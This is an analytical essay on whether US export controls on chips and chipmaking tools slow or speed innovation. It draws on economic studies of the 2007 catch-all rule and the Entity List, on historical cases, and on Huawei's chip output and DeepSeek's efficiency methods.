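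Allen doubts that selling more would prevent this. If the United States offered China its nuclear submarines, he writes, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards. That is a good argument about the Chinese government, but commercial factories choose machines partly on price and reliability, and a Chinese toolmaker finds most of the faults in its machines only when factories use them.

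### Machine tools and satellites

Two American industries lost much of their world market after the US government restricted their exports. Critics of export controls often cite both as warnings, but one case supports the warning much more strongly than the other.

American companies' share of world output of machine tools, which cut and shape metal, fell from nearly a fifth in 1980 to less than a tenth by 1986. The United States had restricted sales of advanced models to the Soviet bloc, and its companies complained that it enforced the common Western rules more strictly than its allies did. But the controls can explain only a small part of the decline, because most of the damage happened in the American market, where they didn't apply. Imports rose from about a quarter of American purchases to about half over the same years. Japanese companies had developed cheap, reliable computer-controlled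 machines that small workshops could use, and the strong dollar made them cheaper still. American manufacturers had also let customers wait many months for orders in the late 1970s.

They also failed to keep advanced machines from the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan illegally sold the Soviets large milling machines for shaping submarine propellers, with control systems from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. American companies were losing sales to competitors that could make equivalent machines and, in this case, were willing to break the rules.

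The satellite case is stronger evidence against controls. American companies had helped investigate failed Chinese rocket launches, and Congress concluded that this had improved China's missile technology, so from March 1999 it treated commercial satellites and their parts as weapons for export purposes. A foreign buyer needed a State Department licence even for routine technical discussions. The US share of world satellite exports fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005, by the American industry's own count. The US share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell less, from just over 60 per cent in the late 1990s to about 40 per cent in the mid-2000s.

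European companies could already build comparable satellites. Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, designed a version without the American parts that the controls covered, and in 2007 a Chinese rocket launched one for a Chinese customer. But the controls coincided with a collapse in the satellite market. Iridium, a satellite phone company, went bankrupt in 1999, and orders fell sharply after the telecommunications crash. American companies' earlier market share was also unusually high because they had built most of the large satellite networks of the late 1990s. Their share would have fallen without the controls, though probably not as far.

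The United States has since regained its dominance in satellites. SpaceX builds far more of them than anyone else, for its own Starlink network, and did not need the lost export customers to do so. The AI boom may similarly give toolmakers enough demand outside China to keep improving their machines.

ASML is harder to replace than the satellite makers were, because no other company sells EUV machines. Applied and Lam are closer to the satellite makers' position, since their etching and deposition machines compete with Tokyo Electron's and increasingly with Naura's and AMEC's. ASML's immersion machines fall in between, because Nikon also makes them but sells far fewer. If the United States restricted American tools while Japan allowed equivalent sales, much of the Chinese business would go to Japanese companies, as the satellite business went to Europe. Tokyo Electron, which already works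 close to the frontier, would then have more money and more reason to do research, so the world would lose less research than the American companies did. If Japan and the Netherlands joined the ban, the foreign toolmakers would all lose that business, and Chinese suppliers would have a larger protected market in which to improve.

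## Whether firms cut off from imports innovate more

A protected home market helps Chinese toolmakers only if they can do the research needed to take advantage of it. Restrictions give them and their customers a stronger reason to do that research, but also deprive them of machines, parts and colleagues. Economists, mostly studying China, have tried to measure which effect is larger and have reached opposite conclusions, sometimes about the same list of companies.

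### How losing an import changes research

Suppose a Chinese manufacturer needs 100,000 sensors and can import them for $100 each, or $10 million. It could develop its own for $3 million and then make them for $90 each, but that would total $12 million, so it imports. Then a ban leaves only an inferior sensor to buy, which effectively costs the firm $150 once it allows for the poorer quality. Buying would now cost the equivalent of $15 million, so the firm develops its own. The ban has added $3 million of research spending, but it has left the firm $2 million worse off, and the new sensor is much like one that already existed.

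A ban also gives Chinese sensor makers new customers, as Wang argued of Huawei's suppliers, so the market-size effect works in their favour.

Firms cut off from an imported input can also look for ways to use less of it. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, explain when this is worthwhile. If the price of an input doubles relative to wages and firms reduce their use of it, relative to labour, by less than half, they spend relatively more on it. An invention that saves a tenth of the input then becomes more valuable. Economists call such an input a complement to labour. If firms can easily replace the input with labour, they spend relatively less on it and the same invention loses value. Computing power is probably a complement for AI developers, because hiring more people doesn't make up for chips that a training run lacks.

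All this assumes that the firm can still do the research. An imported machine may be a research tool, and its supplier's engineers may know best how to use it. AI developers are especially exposed because they test new methods on the same chips they use to train models.

A firm under restrictions may also lose foreign customers. *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies American import tariffs, which made it harder for Chinese firms to sell to the United States but did not stop them buying from it. Firms more exposed to the tariffs filed fewer patents, and the wording of their patents became less similar to that of American patents, especially recent ones. A restriction that cuts a firm off from both its suppliers and its foreign customers therefore has opposing effects on its research.

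### The 2007 rule on goods with military uses

The most detailed evidence for forced substitution comes from *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It studies the "China Military Catch-All Rule", which the United States introduced in June 2007, long before the AI controls. The rule covered products with both civilian and military uses, including some semiconductors. American exporters needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a product would go to a military use in China. Many couldn't work out what links their customers had to the military and preferred not to sell.

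A 2006 draft of the rule covered 77 product groups. After public comments, the Commerce Department reviewed how useful each product was to the military, how much of it American firms exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. It dropped 18 groups and kept 59. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese manufacturers that had imported products from any of the 59 groups before 2007 with those that had imported products only from the 18. They used customs, company and patent records for about 10,000 firms, ending in 2013.

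The rule cut the value of the controlled goods these firms imported from the United States by 89.5 per cent relative to the comparison group. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of what the firms lost. The firms then increased research spending by 49.1 per cent and patent applications by 41.3 per cent, and the number of inventors named on their patents rose by 30.4 per cent. Patent applications related to the controlled products rose by 65.1 per cent. Applications on other subjects rose by 41.6 per cent, which suggests that the firms were doing more than replacing the missing imports. Private firms accounted for most of the response, and firms that already had patents increased their patenting the most.

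Chinese suppliers of the controlled products responded more narrowly. Their patent applications related to those products rose by 361 per cent, while their other applications did not change significantly. The increase was small in absolute terms, at 0.07 more patents per supplier each year, or about 90 a year across the 1,321 suppliers in the sample.

The estimated response of existing suppliers could also be too large, because the tax records that link suppliers to customers begin in 2014 and Liu and colleagues assumed that the same links had existed all along. A company that invented a substitute after 2007 and won its customer because of it would look in these data like an established supplier that the rule had prompted to innovate.

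The main result is more reliable, though the exact size of the increase in research spending is doubtful. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a very similar one, patenting still rose, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. To check whether the firms were simply copying foreign technology, they also looked at the number of patents granted to these firms, which rose too. Since 2008, Chinese law has barred patents on anything already public anywhere in the world.

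A harder problem is that officials selected the 18 products for having the clearest military uses, and did so at about the time Beijing began its technology megaprojects. If the Chinese government was spending most heavily on the technologies that Washington cared most about, that money could explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues adjusted for state ownership and for trade in each industry, but neither adjustment would fully account for such spending.

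The extra innovation had not made the affected firms more successful by 2013. Their sales fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent relative to the comparison firms. In *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge*, Blanding and Wen (2026) present the research as a warning that restrictions can lead to the breakthroughs they aim to prevent. That warning goes further than the evidence, which concerns spending and patents. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the firms became much more productive.

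### Companies on the Entity List

Studies of the Entity List follow companies that the US government has named individually. In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) matched Chinese companies added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies in the same sector and with similar patenting histories. After listing, the listed companies' patent applications fell by 9.9 per cent, or by 14 per cent when weighted by later citations.

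The loss of American collaborators seems to explain the decline in patenting. American inventors had contributed to about a third of the patents that Chinese applicants obtained through the American, European and international systems between 2002 and 2012. Listed companies later worked with fewer American inventors. The researchers first attributed the decline "entirely" to companies that had previously worked with Americans, then changed this to "primarily" in a 2025 revision. Listed companies that had never had American collaborators filed more patents than before, as forced substitution would predict.

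Companies that already had many patents lost less, as did companies in sectors where China was closer to the American level. This fits the evidence from 2007, when experienced patenters responded most strongly. A company that can already do advanced research is better able to replace what it loses.

Other researchers studying the same list found the opposite. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* covers companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and reports that being put on the list increased both research spending and patent applications, mainly where competition was intense and production costs were high. Liu, Ruan and Zheng, in the preliminary study that also covered American suppliers, found increases at companies on the list, at other Chinese importers of the same products and at Chinese suppliers. But Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology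 Sanction and Firm R&D*, used data from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending, in total or as a share of sales.

*U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* may reconcile some of these findings. Research intensity, the ratio of research spending to the size of the business, rose by 16.58 per cent in the year after listing, partly because of government subsidies. The rise was larger at state-owned companies. Innovation output changed little or fell, so the companies were apparently paying more for the same results, as one would expect if they had lost good equipment and colleagues.

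Higher research intensity doesn't necessarily mean more research. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listed companies' revenue fell by an average of 58 per cent relative to similar companies, their assets by 36 per cent and their staff by 33 per cent. If a company loses 58 per cent of its revenue and raises the share it spends on research by a sixth, its research spending still falls by about half. This calculation only illustrates the point and isn't an estimate for any real group, because the two studies cover different companies.

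The financial losses are uncertain. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese organisations on the list had enough data, including at least three years of accounts after listing. The sample therefore omits companies that collapsed quickly, which may partly explain why Albertson and colleagues found no significant change in solvency. On the other hand, a listed company might move its business to a new subsidiary to get around the restrictions, and its revenue would then seem to disappear when it had only moved. The companies studied were also fairly small, with average revenue of about 700 million yuan ($100 million) before listing, so the results are weak evidence about Huawei.

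### Why the studies disagree

The table leaves out differences in method, but it shows how much depends on which firms the researchers studied and what they counted.

| Study | Restriction | Chinese firms studied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on goods | Importers of controlled goods | Research spending up 49 per cent, patents up 41 per cent |
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on goods | Suppliers of similar goods | Related patents up 361 per cent from a tiny base |
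| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Listed companies | Patents down 10 per cent, or 14 per cent adjusted for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | Listed companies | No increase in research spending |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Entity List | Listed companies | Research intensity up 17 per cent, output flat or down |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Entity List | Listed companies | Research spending and patents up |
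| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Entity List | Listed companies, their industry peers and suppliers | Research spending and patents up |

When a rule restricts only certain goods, buyers can still import everything else and work with American inventors. A company on the Entity List needs a licence for almost any American product or technology, and foreign banks, customers and researchers may also avoid it. It therefore has to replace more with fewer outside resources. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the 2007 results and the World Bank's, but it can't explain why studies of the Entity List disagree with one another.

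The evidence on suppliers is more consistent. Cao and colleagues traced patent citations and found that Chinese patenting rose modestly in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned fields, and fell in fields that depend on them. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026) report the same pattern among firms in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*. Sanctioned firms and those downstream of them suffered, while upstream firms became more productive and produced more original inventions. The upstream firms gained customers without losing their own access to American technology. For AI hardware, this suggests that Huawei's suppliers are more likely to benefit from its listing than Huawei itself. But Chinese toolmakers that have lost access to American parts are in a worse position than the suppliers in these studies.

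Patent counts are a poor measure of innovation here, because Chinese companies have other reasons to file patents. A company that Washington has just listed may want to show Beijing that it deserves support. Subsidies can also shift research between companies without increasing the total. Albertson and colleagues cite research finding that Russian companies sanctioned after 2014 gained revenue and capital because the state compensated them with subsidies, contracts and loans, while other companies found it harder to borrow. If China does the same, a study that compares listed companies with unlisted ones will count the unlisted companies' losses as part of the listed companies' gain.

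Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since inventors might avoid citing a sanctioned company even if its work is good. But fewer citations can't fully explain the World Bank's result, because the number of patents fell too.

The length of the study period does not seem to be the main reason the findings differ. Firms should need time to replace imports they can no longer buy, and most Entity List studies cover only a few years after listing. But Liu and colleagues found that research rose within two years of the 2007 rule, while Cao and colleagues found that the decline in advanced patents became clearer after two years. If time were the main explanation, the early results would be more alike.

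How completely a restriction cuts firms off probably matters more. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission working paper, examines monthly trade in 32 semiconductor-related product groups before and after four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023. The controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21 per cent. American exports of chipmaking equipment did not change significantly, while equipment exports to China from other producing countries rose by 66.2 per cent, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139 per cent for the European Union and 65 per cent for Japan.

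Bonnet and colleagues describe this as an unintended effect of unilateral controls, which led Chinese buyers to turn to other suppliers in case the rules tightened. Stockpiling and ASML's backlog explain some of it. American sales held up, so the European and Japanese machines can't simply have replaced American ones. Chinese factories had more foreign equipment after the controls than before, so they had little immediate need for Chinese substitutes, though fear of a later ban could still persuade them to try some. The 2007 importers lost more than half of their foreign supply, so their response may be a better guide to the effects of a full ban on tools than to those of the controls so far.

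### French cotton and Japanese magnets

In two cases outside the current dispute, firms forced to find substitutes for imports adopted what the leader already knew in one case and invented something new in the other.

Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, studied Napoleon's blockade of British goods, which began in 1806. Britain had mechanised cotton spinning, and French spinners couldn't compete with its yarn. Smugglers kept the trade going, but the new routes made British goods much more expensive in northern France than in the south, where routes changed little. This let Juhász compare French regions that gained a lot of protection with those that gained little. Mechanised spinning grew much faster in the more protected regions, and the effect lasted. In Juhász's 2015 draft, each additional spindle that a region had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about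 three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887.

The blockade kept out a competing product rather than an input. Britain also restricted inputs by banning exports of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. These bans are closer to today's limits on chipmaking tools, and they seem to have slowed France. The French obtained blueprints and some British and Irish engineers, but lacked the practical knowledge that workers gained by running the machines. In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies, an early spinning machine, compared with Britain's 18,000. American controls on AI hardware combine both policies by withholding machines and protecting Chinese suppliers from foreign competition.

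France ended the wars with a larger cotton industry, but built it with technology that Britain already had. Juhász said in an interview with Smith (2018), *Testing the infant-industry argument*, that arguments for protecting young industries work only for countries "not at the technology frontier". The blockade is good evidence that temporary protection can help a country catch up, but not that it made the world's best spinning machines improve faster.

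Rare earths are a much better example for the view that restrictions could speed up the frontier. These metals go into powerful magnets, batteries and catalysts, and in 2009 China mined almost all of the world's supply. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72 per cent, and in September, according to reports at the time, it halted shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute. Prices rose between 10 and 45 times. China removed the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

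Alfaro and colleagues worked out how much of each rare earth was used by each 4-digit manufacturing industry, and how hard it was to replace. They then used a language model to identify patents for using rare earths more efficiently or doing without them. Outside China, industries with one standard deviation more exposure produced 7.4 per cent more of these patents after 2010. Their exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, and their productivity improved relative to less exposed industries. Inside China, where manufacturers still had plenty of rare earths, such patenting did not clearly change.

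Many of the firms that responded were already among the world's best. Toyota and Honda announced work on products that needed less of the metals, and Daesung Electric, a Korean company, patented a position sensor with no rare earth magnet, citing the recent price rise. Nobody could buy these designs from a more advanced competitor, so they added to the world's technical knowledge.

Even here, the gain to overall progress is uncertain. Alfaro and colleagues compared industries with one another and adjusted for how much each patented in total, so they measured a change in the direction of research rather than its amount. Their economic model also matched the data only if more invention in one area made invention elsewhere harder, which they suggest may be because researchers are scarce. In the model, the new technology offset almost all of the economic damage outside China. The surge in patents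 ended once supplies returned.

TSMC and ASML have already solved most of the problems that Chinese chipmakers face today, so the chipmakers are more like the French spinners than like Toyota. Chinese AI developers are much closer to the leaders in their field. Their work is more like Toyota's, because there may be no existing answer to copy when they look for ways to train a model with fewer chips.

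### From more research to a faster frontier

A restriction can increase a company's research while reducing the amount of new work it does. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 engineers work on things nobody has done before. After losing an import, the company hires 49 more engineers, an increase similar to the one in research spending after 2007, but assigns 70 to recreating the import. That leaves 79 for everything else. If 30% of them do new work, as before, the company now has about 24 engineers on new work instead of 30.

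The 2007 importers don't seem to have gone that far, since their patents on other subjects also rose. But if they hired their additional inventors from other Chinese companies, research in the country as a whole rose by less than 49 per cent, and possibly not at all. Comparing affected and unaffected companies can't rule this out, and would exaggerate the effect if the inventors came from the unaffected ones.

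Han and colleagues describe the usual outcome of separating Chinese and American technology as "reinventing the wheel". Chinese companies file more patents but make less profit, while American companies show no comparable effect. That is what one would expect if much of the work went into replacing products that were already for sale. Lower profits don't prove that the inventions were copies, though, because a company can make a real advance and still earn less than it did with cheap imports.

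Catching up can still advance the frontier eventually. A Chinese company that has rebuilt an American product may go on to improve it, and its engineers will have learned things they would not have learned as customers. Until then, the effect on the frontier is likely to be small. Suppose that firms in the restricted country do 10 per cent of the world's research in some field, and a ban raises their research by half. The world total grows by 5 per cent. If only a fifth of the additional work is new, research at the frontier grows by 1 per cent. Foreign firms would cancel that gain if lost sales led them to cut their own research by slightly more than 1 per cent.

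Lost collaboration also works against faster progress in both countries. Cao and colleagues found no overall change in patenting at American companies in the sanctioned fields, but those that had worked with Chinese inventors patented significantly less. In *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) built an economic model in which trade spreads knowledge and firms choose how much research to do. In their simulation, American export controls slow technological progress in both countries because much less knowledge reaches China and American firms do less research. This is the most direct estimate of how controls affect progress in both countries, but it describes whole economies rather than AI, where American chip designers have had other customers waiting.

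Methods that save computing power are the main exception to this arithmetic, since American laboratories can use any that Chinese developers publish. One such method could therefore matter more to the frontier than thousands of patents on replacement parts, yet barely show up in the studies of patents. Its effect also depends on how soon someone else would have found it. American laboratories were short of chips too, so they had strong reasons to look for the same savings, and a discovery that Chinese developers made under pressure may have advanced the frontier by only a few months.

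## Chinese chips and models under restriction

Four years after the October 2022 rules, Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia, yet Chinese developers release many of the best models that anyone can download. Forced substitution could therefore reach the global frontier through Chinese chips or Chinese models and methods, though the chips are much further behind.

### What Huawei can make

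The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. Huawei made about 800,000 in 2025, which matches a deliberately generous assumption by the Council on Foreign Relations. Epoch adjusts for differences between chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power on paper. By this measure, Huawei's 2026 output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million. At the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, its output would be 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

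Huawei's current flagship chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and a seventh that of Nvidia's B300. It is also less powerful than Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, which has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processors. Huawei now depends more on SMIC and has made each processor about 40 per cent smaller, probably because SMIC's larger processors too often contain a defect.

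Memory limits the number of chips even more than SMIC does. Epoch's breakdown for 2026 shows how much Huawei still relies on foreign supplies.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

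Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch expects the last of them to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly from a low base. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. If Huawei also smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, its output in 2028 would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

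Huawei announced a faster chip schedule in September 2026. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, account for the new schedule and still expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

Imports could add more computing power in China than Huawei does. An H200 has the same computing power as an H100, so if most of the 879,000 American chips that the Commerce Department approved for China were H200s, they would roughly equal Huawei's entire output for 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

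The same gap appears at individual sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye estimated the campus's power capacity from satellite images of its rooftop cooling equipment, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably filled the buildings. Of the other Chinese sites they examined, only two were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

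The largest AI data centre anywhere had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the record has since doubled every seven months. Horinger is therefore a little over two years behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at the same rate, Horinger will then have less than 3 per cent of the largest site's capacity.

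A lack of buildings or electricity doesn't explain this. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of capacity in data centres of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the United States. But China has far fewer good chips to put in its data centres.

### Running models and training them

Huawei's chips are already good enough to run a large commercial service. At the start of December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950, and said the chips were handling substantial customer traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives the company's figures for a two-hour period, in which the typical answer began after 277 milliseconds and then arrived at about 138 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Much of this speed comes from reusing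 earlier work. Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) reports that the system had already processed and stored 97.2 per cent of the incoming text.

Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese industry institute, told the newspaper that moving such services to Chinese chips could free better chips for developing the next generation of models. Huawei's chips could therefore help frontier research even if the researchers never used them.

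Training a model on Huawei's chips is harder than running one, because thousands of chips have to exchange results continuously for weeks. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the final run took about a month. LongCat 2.0 performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

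Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 matches about three Huawei Ascend 950DTs for running models, but eight to ten for training them. On those figures, 50,000 of the Huawei chips would take about 49 days to complete the main training run of a model like Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from Moonshot, while 50,000 GB300s would take about five. That final run may use only a fifth of the computing that a new model requires, with experiments using much of the rest. A developer could tolerate one slow training run more easily than a year of slow experiments.

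The same difference affects how soon Chinese developers will feel the end of H200 shipments. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chinese technology analyst Chen Jing said that existing H20s and H200s could sustain companies' current operations for six to 12 months. Companies would face greater difficulty when they needed larger clusters to train their next flagship models.

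### If SMIC had bought EUV machines in 2019

Huawei's position would be much stronger if SMIC could make chips with ASML's EUV machines. In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Chris Miller thinks that if the Dutch government had let ASML deliver its first EUV machine to China in 2019, SMIC would have bought many more and Beijing would have increased its support. SMIC would then probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC but well ahead of Samsung and Intel. CXMT, which can't buy EUV machines either, would have found it easier to make good HBM.

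This may be too optimistic about SMIC, since TSMC still makes most of the world's leading AI chips even though Samsung and Intel also have EUV machines. But SMIC would have had Chinese customers eager for a domestic supplier and a government willing to pay for years of losses.

World chip supply would have grown by less than SMIC's added output. Miller expects that Western firms would have invested less in their own factories, fearing that SMIC would drive down profits as Chinese factories have done with older kinds of chip. ASML also couldn't fill all its orders, so selling machines to SMIC would have left fewer for TSMC or Samsung.

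The restriction has left the world with fewer advanced chips, unless other producers would have cut output by as much as SMIC would have added without it. Some of the loss falls on American developers, because Chinese companies with a good domestic supplier would have ordered less from Nvidia, leaving more of TSMC's manufacturing capacity and South Korea's memory for other customers.

Restrictions on chips may therefore speed up the frontier, while restrictions on tools may slow it. A ban on selling finished chips to China can send them to American laboratories instead, but a ban on tools prevents some chips from being made. How much the tool restriction has slowed the frontier so far depends on whether SMIC would otherwise have mastered EUV by 2023, when demand for AI chips took off.

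### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models vary more than estimates of the gap in chips. In a 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said that people in China often spoke of a gap of one or two years. By July 2025 Miller judged from benchmarks that the two countries' models were fairly evenly matched. He concluded that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, but thought the gap might grow as American companies built much larger clusters.

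A year later DeepSeek apparently thought it had fallen well behind. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reports minutes of a 2026 meeting between Liang and investors. According to the minutes, DeepSeek trailed the leading American companies by about 12 to 18 months and hoped to cut the gap to between three and six months. Neither Liang nor the company had confirmed the minutes. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that Bloomberg had not verified a transcript of the meeting that spread online, but that Liang's frustration over the leak was part of the reason DeepSeek paused its next round of fundraising.

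Two months later Everlyn and colleagues placed China "at the frontier of the global model race", citing two open models, GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the minutes, since Moonshot may be ahead of DeepSeek. Benchmarks can also make a trailing developer look closer to the frontier than it is, because developers can optimize for tests whose contents they know. Liang had a reason to stress the shortage of computing power, since he was raising money partly to buy more, but he had little reason to exaggerate how far behind DeepSeek was.

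The best Chinese models are therefore probably between a few months and a year and a half behind. The gap seems to have narrowed until 2025, and there is no clear evidence that it has narrowed since. Liang reportedly said that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) for each token, while China's most advanced models use tens of billions. Cunningham puts Kimi K3 at 104 billion, about an eighth of the American figure.

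### DeepSeek and the case for scarcity

DeepSeek is the most frequently cited evidence that a shortage of chips produces better methods. Its V2 model, released in May 2024, had two important innovations. The first, multi-head latent attention, compresses the intermediate results that a model stores to avoid repeating calculations on earlier text. These results take up more of the chip's memory as the text grows, and DeepSeek's method reduces them to between 5 and 13 per cent of their usual size. The second is DeepSeek's own version of a mixture of experts, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few for each token. DeepSeek charged about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and Liang said it still made a small profit.

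Two later models made DeepSeek famous. In December 2024 it reported training V3, a model at about the level of GPT-4, for $5.6 million. That figure covers the final training run but not the research and experiments before it. In January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, and priced it at about 4 per cent of the price of OpenAI's o1.

These were developed with some access to American hardware. DeepSeek had acquired about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls, and it trained V3 on H800s, which it could buy legally until October 2023. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out that the H800 matched the H100's computing performance. To cope with the H800's slower links, DeepSeek scheduled V3's training so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them. This is the clearest example of a technique suited to the restrictions, but it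 is less useful to an American laboratory whose chips have fast links.

Liang has given evidence for both sides. In 2024 he said money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said the company was studying new model designs to get stronger models from limited resources. In the unconfirmed transcript of the 2026 meeting, which The Low Down translated in part, Liang says American companies don't develop the ability to control costs "because they don't have to do it". But when an interviewer asked in 2024 how latent attention began, Liang did not mention the chip ban. He said a young researcher had reviewed how attention methods were evolving and decided to design an alternative, and that a team then spent months making it work.

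RAND argues that efficiency would have improved anyway. Better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months for over a decade, and American companies have also produced small, cheap models. RAND adds that if scarcity were good for innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the industry. This is less convincing, because scarcity could lead a company to invent efficient methods without making it the leader. A better argument is that a shortage of chips also limits how many ideas researchers can test.

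According to the minutes, DeepSeek achieved results comparable to the American leaders' with about a twentieth of their computing power. A follower would need far less computing power than the leaders even without exceptional efficiency. Over the 12 to 18 months by which DeepSeek trailed, RAND's eight-month trend would cut the computing power needed to match an older model by a factor of three to five. The leaders' computing power also grew over that period, by a factor of three to six if it kept pace with the record for the largest data centre. Together, these trends would let an ordinary follower match the leaders' older models with between a ninth and a twenty-eighth of their current computing power. A twentieth is well within that range, though the calculation is rough.

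DeepSeek would have needed to save money even without restrictions, because it was a small company competing with Google and benefited from serving its models cheaply. According to the minutes, by 2026 it couldn't have afforded to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it had spent all of its new funding on computing power. Ordinary cost pressure probably explains most of what DeepSeek invented. The chip ban added to that pressure and influenced some of the engineering, but it also deprived DeepSeek's researchers of useful hardware.

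DeepSeek may have needed Huawei's chips less than its move to them suggests. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, citing the leaked minutes, reports that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s. Liang reportedly told investors that larger Chinese companies needed these chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese alternative.

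### Whether Chinese work moves the frontier

A follower can speed up the frontier by overtaking the leaders, by developing methods that the leaders adopt, or by making them race. Chinese developers don't seem close to overtaking the leaders in general-purpose models. They would need better methods to make up for a large and growing disadvantage in computing power, and American companies could copy any methods they published.

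Video generation is an exception. Everlyn and colleagues describe Seedance, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, as the best video model in the world. If they are right, a restriction that slows ByteDance directly slows the frontier in video generation. That slowdown probably matters little for the most advanced general systems, and DeepSeek considers video generation peripheral to its main goal.

American developers have adopted some Chinese methods. The best-documented example is group relative policy optimisation, a training technique that DeepSeek published in 2024. A model writes several answers to the same question, and training rewards each according to how its score compares with the group's average. This saves memory and computing power because it doesn't need the second large model that the older method used to estimate how good an answer should be. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit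 laboratory in Seattle, switched to the technique for its Tülu 3.1 model in early 2025. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, also applied DeepSeek V2's training setup to his own models, according to ChinaTalk.

Other American engineers have adapted their software to run Chinese models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found a fault in Nvidia's code for one part of DeepSeek V4's design, and Nvidia accepted its correction. DeepSeek's newly released software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so American companies can use the parts that aren't specific to Huawei. These changes make open models cheaper to run, but they don't by themselves make the most capable models better.

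There is no comparable public case of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google using a Chinese method in a leading model. This is only weak evidence that they haven't done so, because they disclose little about how they build their models and can read DeepSeek's public papers.

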